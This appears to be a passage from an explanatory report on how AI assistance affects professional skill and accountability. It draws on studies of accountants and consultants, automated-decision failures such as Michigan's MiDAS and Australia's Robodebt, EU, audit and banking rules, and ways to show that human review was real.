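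These differences may not all be due to AI, because efficient accountants and well-run firms may have been more likely to adopt it. Using more accounts makes records more detailed, but not necessarily more correct. A pilot experiment that assigned AI help at random gives more direct evidence of accuracy. Participants with the help categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the software's confidence was low. According to Stanford GSB, junior staff more often accepted suggestions the software had marked as uncertain, and gained less from using it. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants might also underuse the suggestions. Showing reviewers which suggestions are uncertain may therefore help junior staff less than experienced accountants, even though junior staff need more help.

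Experienced accountants also used the AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which are income earned or costs incurred before any money changes hands. Accruals require more judgement, so a wrong suggestion is harder to spot.

The experienced accountants had learned their trade before generative AI existed, so the results don't show whether today's juniors will develop the same judgement while using it. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* lists as an open question how to prepare people who have never worked without AI. Choi and Xie's registered plan for the research includes accountants' development as an outcome, but its example measures, a satisfaction survey and staff retention, would not show whether an accountant could still do the work without AI.

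### What consultants learned from three ways of working

A study of 244 junior staff at the Boston Consulting Group looked at how people's use of AI affects what they learn. Each consultant had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment, and write a memo to its chief executive. They had interview notes, business data and GPT-4, and could use the AI however they liked. The researchers sorted the consultants into groups by analysing nearly 5,000 of their interactions with GPT-4.

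| Group | Share of consultants | How they used AI | Skills they built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | For specific questions and polishing, while doing the analysis themselves | Knowledge of the business problem |
| Cyborgs | 60% | In a continuous exchange at every stage | Skill in working with AI |
| Self-automators | 27% | For almost the whole task | Neither |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one centaur who asked AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Among the self-automators, 44% accepted the AI's output unchanged.

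Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, report that centaurs most often recommended the right brand. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, while self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. Cyborgs sometimes asked the AI to check its own work and then believed its confident defence of a wrong answer.

The consultants chose their own way of working, so the more capable ones may have preferred to work as centaurs. Only about 34 consultants worked this way. The evidence on skills is weaker than that on accuracy, because it comes from recorded interactions and from interviews after a single task. It shows what people practised and what they said about it, but not what they could do without AI a month later.

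An analyst who just approves an investigation agent's verdicts works much more like a self-automator than a centaur, even if the bank has carefully divided the work between analyst and agent.

### Whether harder cases teach more

Supporters of automation reply that routine work teaches little after the first few weeks, and that juniors will learn more if they spend the time on difficult cases. Deloitte expects its trainees to move sooner to work that requires judgement. Its new training covers skills including communication, problem solving and scepticism.

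Choi and Xie's results support part of this argument, since accountants who used AI spent more time checking quality and talking to clients. But the study didn't test whether they learned more from this work. At AccComp, one accountant thought automation would give people time to understand the subject more deeply, but the opposite happened with fixed assets.

Earlier technologies give some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that there is still little evidence that AI causes skill loss, and that a large body of research on previous technologies suggests the opposite.

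Automation also doesn't increase the number of difficult cases. In the earlier banking example, the filter flagged 20,880 transactions, of which 900 were suspicious. If 20 analysts share them, each reads 1,044 alerts, including 45 suspicious ones. If an agent correctly closes 90% of the harmless alerts, 2,898 alerts are left for people. The same 20 analysts still get 45 suspicious ones each, but have about seven times as long for each alert. If the bank keeps only three analysts, each gets 300 suspicious ones, but far fewer people learn the job.

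The analysts would also read far fewer harmless alerts, but they need to know what an honest shop's payments look like to recognise a dishonest one's. Analysts learn most from difficult cases when they later find out the right answer, which often doesn't happen in money-laundering work.

### Remedies and whether anyone has tested them

The most direct remedy is to reserve some cases for people to work on without AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, considers lost skill easier to treat in principle than other harms to learning, because teachers can bring back the practice that AI displaced. AccComp's recovery supports this, but it took many months, and the firm introduced compulsory training and workshops at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the manual work contributed.

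Regular practice need not take much time. Suppose an analyst takes 40 minutes to investigate an alert alone and 10 minutes with an agent. If analysts do 5% of their alerts alone, the average alert takes 11.5 minutes, and the bank keeps 95% of the time saved. An analyst who handles 2,000 alerts a year would do 100 of them alone. These could be the same cases on which the bank hides the agent's verdict to measure automation bias. Whether 100 cases a year are enough to maintain an analyst's skill is unknown.

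Rotating staff between reviewing an agent's work and doing full investigations would give more of them practice. It would also reduce the risk of a firm losing its knowledge when one person leaves, as happened at AccComp. AccComp later changed its policy so that know-how should come from the whole team, with the team leader as a last resort. We found no test of whether rotation preserves skill in auditing or compliance.

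Thomson Reuters Institute's *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* recommends that juniors learn through simulations instead of "by osmosis". Simulated cases have known answers, so trainees can find out what they missed. *Accounting Firms Need an AI 'Apprenticeship Ledger'* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes such a ledger to protect how juniors acquire judgement. In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh reports that Kate Kellogg, who co-wrote the consultant study, suggests letting new employees experiment with AI and giving them feedback on the results. As they gain expertise, the software could show how uncertain its answers are or require them to answer some questions before they start.

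*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes one remedy that researchers have tried with practitioners, a tool that showed them colleagues' reasons for decisions in similar past cases. Participants said it helped them judge when to trust the AI and when to rely on their own expertise. This is encouraging evidence about how they used AI, but it doesn't show whether they kept their skills.

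Firms are changing their training without waiting for better evidence. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that all four firms have recently overhauled their graduate programmes or are restructuring them.

Managers can look for early signs of skill loss by asking staff to explain a figure. When the head of AccComp's accounting unit asked where some numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant replied that they were from the program's report. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest checking whether people still follow what the software does, keep up with the rules and examine its output, since these habits are easier to observe than skill.

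A bank could test whether new analysts learn more when they do some alerts alone. It would randomly assign them either to do that or to work with an agent on every alert. After a year, both groups would judge the same set of cases with known answers. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 25 analysts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight points between the groups' average scores. The analysts should take the test both with and without the agent, because practice that helps them work alone may not make them better at catching the agent's mistakes.

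## Who decides and who answers for the decision

An expert's skill protects people only if the expert can still change the outcome. Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud, fine them and start collecting the money, often before any official had looked at the case.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It searched for signs of fraud and also decided whether fraud had occurred. A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019):

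1. MiDAS compared a person's claim with wage records from employers and flagged mismatches.
2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply.
3. If the person didn't reply, or chose certain answers, it concluded that the person had lied on purpose.
4. It ended any benefits and added interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The state could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

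Two cases in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) show how this affected claimants. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the state's hearing office returned his case to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. When the agency eventually reviewed the information he had sent, it found that he had been entitled to the benefits. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency also took his tax refunds and rejected his appeal as late, but then reconsidered and decided in his favour.

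The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The Associated Press (2017) reported the error rate for cases the computer had decided. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for cases in which staff had played some part.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share overturned |
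|---|---|---|
| Software alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 47.5% |

The 93% is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims that MiDAS handled wrongly, so its precision was about 7%. The bank's filter in the million-transaction example was even less precise, at 4.3%. It was still worth using because analysts read every alert before anything happened to the customer, whereas in Michigan the flag itself was the decision.

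Findings with staff involvement were reversed less often than those without it, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't measure what the staff contributed. Almost half of the findings with staff involvement were still reversed as wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages. If someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight, the average is $500 a week. That makes it look as if the person hid wages while claiming benefits. An official who saw only the average would probably agree with the software.

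The people accused also had trouble finding out what they were accused of. In April 2016 the state's auditor general concluded that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). US Representative Sander Levin told Michigan Public (2016) that fully automated fraud findings had violated federal law, and called for a review of every case.

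The agency returned the money it had taken from Bauserman and Broe in 2015, but they had to wait until July 2022 for the Michigan Supreme Court to rule, by four votes to three, that they could sue the state for damages. The majority reasoned that a constitutional right needs a remedy and that no other adequate one existed. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create such a claim. The court decided only whether the case could proceed, not whether the agency had violated the claimants' rights.

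Bridge Michigan reports that 40,000 people were wrongly flagged and that the state settled a class action for $20 million in autumn 2022. In a letter to the state's auditor general, the agency's director, Dale (2023), acknowledged the 93% error rate and described a $78 million replacement for MiDAS.

### Three other public-sector cases

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent the riskiest to staff for review. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the staff were not told why a score was high, so they had little to base a judgement on. Having a nationality other than Dutch raised the score, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

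Officials also often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error because they believed the law left them no choice. For years, the country's highest administrative court agreed. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well. The government resigned in January 2021. Reading individual files more carefully would not have solved this problem, because the reviewers didn't think they could reduce a disproportionate demand.

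Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the step in which officials gathered evidence. Officials had previously looked into differences between a person's tax records and the income they had reported while on benefits, sometimes by contacting employers. From 2015 the government left recipients to explain the difference. If they didn't, the system calculated a debt by spreading their annual income evenly across the year's fortnights, the same mistake as Michigan's wage averaging.

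In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, Australia's Federal Court put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, affecting about 433,000 people. The royal commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report, and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no legal basis. An official could not have found this problem by checking the calculations, because the arithmetic was correct.

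The evidence on the US Department of Veterans Affairs comes from journalists rather than an official inquiry. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer on the government's cost-cutting team had used a language model to decide which of the department's contracts were "munchable", meaning they could be cancelled. The program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It recorded around 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. The model had to judge whether the department could do the work itself, but its instructions didn't describe what the department's staff were able to do.

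The program marked more than 2,000 contracts. The department said that its employees reviewed contracts before cancelling them, and the engineer agreed that nobody should simply follow the program's output. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled some of the marked contracts, but this doesn't prove that the program caused the cancellations. To settle the question, the department would have to show what its reviewers read and how often they kept a contract that the program had marked.

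### EU limits on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The regulation's preamble cites monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise. Safeguards normally include the right to have a person review the case and to contest the result.

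An organisation can't avoid these limits by having an employee click "approve". In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

A score can legally count as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score that predicted how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation and the bank might not know enough to give one.

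The judgment could also apply to fraud scores. If a bank freezes nearly every account that scores above the supplier's cut-off, a court might treat the supplier's score as the decision, even though an analyst approves each freeze. That argument is weaker if the score only puts the customer in a queue for investigation and analysts close many of the cases.

The EU AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses discussed here, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital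 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Many of the fraud tools described in earlier sections will probably fall outside the high-risk class:

| Use of AI | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring category |
| Deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits | High-risk |
| Tax authorities' administrative work | Not high-risk as law enforcement, according to the preamble |
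| Scoring journal entries in an audit | Not listed |

A European version of MiDAS would be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it would decide on benefits. A bank that uses software to search for money mules would usually have no oversight duty under the Act, but the GDPR would still protect its customers if the software closed their accounts.

### What auditors must document

US audit rules make the auditor responsible for how software is used, but don't require a person to repeat its work. In 2024 the regulator, the PCAOB, changed its standards on technology-assisted analysis for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses software to pick out unusual items must investigate whether they point to a misstatement or a weak control. If the client supplies electronic information that came from someone else, such as a bank's payment file, the auditor must consider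 whether the client could have altered it. An auditor who uses one analysis for two purposes, such as finding risks and testing a balance, must design it to achieve both.

In June 2025, the UK's FRC published guidance on documentation along with its illustration of a journal-entry tool. The FRC said that clear records matter more when it is hard to follow how a model reaches its results. Those records should cover who oversees the tool, how the firm developed it and made it suitably explainable. According to The Accountant, the regulator wanted documentation to be "proportionate" and also reviewed how the six largest firms certify new tools. It found that they had no formal way to measure how the tools affected audit quality. A firm can therefore have good records of how it approved a tool without knowing whether the tool has improved its audits.

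In March 2026 the FRC added guidance on generative AI and agents, which its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The firm and the engagement partner remain fully responsible for audit quality. Mark Babington, who heads the FRC's standards work, said in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* that the firms and the individuals who sign audits, not the tools, are accountable.

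Auditors can also lose their independence by sharing what their AI finds. The regulator's guidance of 16 November 2026 explains how existing ethical rules apply when auditors pass such findings to a client or let the client use the technology. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, describes four threats:

- **Management.** The auditor's advice becomes so influential that the auditor is in effect helping to run the company.
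- **Self-review.** The auditor has to judge work to which the audit firm contributed. For example, a client might use the firm's anomaly detector as one of its own controls, which the auditor must then test.
- **Self-interest.** The auditor may seem to be demonstrating the technology to win other work.
- **Familiarity.** Regular advice on matters unrelated to the audit may make the auditor seem too close to the managers.

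Umesh (2026) reports in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the risk to auditor independence is greater when the work behind a finding isn't part of the audit. Auditors don't need to document a formal assessment for every finding, and telling the board about a weak control, as audit standards require, doesn't threaten their independence. The guidance adds no new requirements.

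### Bank models and the officer who answers for reports

On 17 April 2026 three US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions caused by a model's errors or misuse. They also withdrew a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends testing models before use, comparing their output with real outcomes and monitoring them for changes. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed.

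The guidance excludes simple fixed rules, generative AI and agents. In a system where a fixed rule raises an alert, a classifier ranks it and an agent investigates it, the guidance covers only the classifier. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced plans to ask the industry about its use of generative AI and agents.

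In November the same regulator published a framework to help its examiners assess such systems. The OCC (2026) calls them "super intelligence", following an executive order that renamed AI, and includes fraud detection among their uses. The framework's main principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. An agent that can close alerts by itself would therefore need closer oversight than one that only summarises them.

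The framework is not binding either, and it creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own approach. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners, along with documents they may request.

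Banks must report suspicious activity, whatever software they use. A US bank must appoint an officer to manage its compliance with anti-money-laundering law. In the UK, a bank's staff report their suspicions to a nominated officer, who decides whether to pass them on to the authorities. An officer who has reasonable grounds for suspicion and doesn't report can go to prison.

No officer can personally check every case. In the million-transaction example, spending 40 minutes on each of the 20,880 alerts would take almost 14,000 hours, and the set-aside transactions would still be unchecked. In practice, senior staff answer for how the arrangement works, including the cut-off, the number of analysts and the checks on closed alerts. After U.S. Bank capped its alerts to suit its staffing, FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000 in 2020. FinCEN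 said he had failed to act on warnings from the compliance staff.

### A drug company that relied on AI agents

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI for the first time, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), went to a small Michigan company that made homeopathic products. The owner had told inspectors that the company used AI agents to help it comply with the rules. The agents wrote its product specifications, procedures and master production records.

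The FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed the documents. The inspectors also found that the company had sold its products without validating the manufacturing process, which means showing that it reliably makes a product of the required quality. The company replied that it hadn't known validation was legally required because the AI agent "never told" it.

The company had skipped a necessary step, which is harder to catch than a wrong figure. A reviewer could have read every document the agent wrote and found each one accurate without noticing the omission. Somebody needed to know the requirements independently of the agent. If the company resumes production, the FDA expects an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and approve any AI output used for compliance.

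The case is weak evidence that AI caused the company's problems. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. The company might have broken the same rules with documents that people had written. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), a lawyer says the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI.

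### Whether requiring a human makes a system safer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Experiments have found that reviewers often miss an algorithm's mistakes, so a rule that relies on reviewers can make a flawed system look safe enough to use. The rule also lets the agency and the supplier blame the employee who approved the result. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

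Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that its planned oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. In Michigan, the agency could have tested MiDAS on a few hundred past cases before using it to fine anyone. With a true error rate near 93%, even 20 cases would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

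Critics' most direct reply is evidence that people sometimes catch a machine's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who decided which calls to investigate. A technical fault had given some cases the wrong risk score, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores. They had other information about the families and were free to depart from the score. Michigan's claimants could not count on the agency's staff having that information or freedom.

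A person can also be useful without correcting many errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person's role may be to treat somebody with dignity, take responsibility or slow a process down. A slower process might have mattered in Michigan. If officials had spent 30 minutes on each of 20,000 fraud findings, the work would have taken about 10,000 hours, and the agency would probably have noticed the sudden increase in accusations.

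The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data quality and record-keeping, so its supporters can argue that it doesn't rely on human oversight alone. This argument is weak for systems outside the high-risk class, which include many fraud tools.

None of these replies shows that oversight usually works, and Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions. The dispute is mainly about who has to prove what before an agency starts using a system. Green's proposal is stronger where a wrong decision can take away somebody's income, because the test costs little compared with years of refunds and lawsuits. The evidence from child-welfare workers in one county gives some reason to think that such a test can be passed, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

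### Evidence that a review was real

A signature shows that somebody approved a decision but not that the person considered it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects the FRC to ask auditors under investigation for records of how they tested a tool, how much they used it, how they reviewed its output and why they trusted the result. For individual decisions, an organisation can keep four kinds of evidence:

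| Evidence | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How long the reviewer had the case open, compared with how long it takes to read | Reviewers approve long files within seconds |
| Information seen | Which original records the reviewer opened | The reviewer saw only a score or the machine's summary |
| Authority to refuse | Who can reject the result, and what happens to people who do | Rejections need a manager's approval but acceptances don't |
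| Overrides | Every departure from the machine's result, with the reason and the later outcome | Reviewers never disagree, or their disagreements are no better than chance |

The time spent on a case is the easiest evidence of review to measure. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's description of the process, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long review time proves less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

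Reviewers need the right information as much as they need time. A Michigan official could have studied an averaged wage for an hour without finding the mistake, but would have found it in a minute by checking the employer's weekly pay records. Logs should therefore record whether the reviewer opened the evidence that could have contradicted the machine's finding.

Authority is harder to see in a log. An organisation can ask reviewers what they would do if they disagreed, then compare their answers with what happened to colleagues who disagreed. U.S. Bank's compliance staff objected to the alert caps but lacked the standing to get them changed, so their objections would not meet the bank regulators' description of effective challenge.

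The number of overrides means little unless the organisation also knows how often the machine is wrong. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors. That reviewer should override about 16 of 1,000 decisions, and the chance of no overrides is about one in 10 million. If the machine is wrong in only one case in 1,000, the same reviewer would have about a 45% chance of making no overrides in 1,000 decisions. When errors are that rare, planted errors are a better test of the reviewer than the number of overrides.
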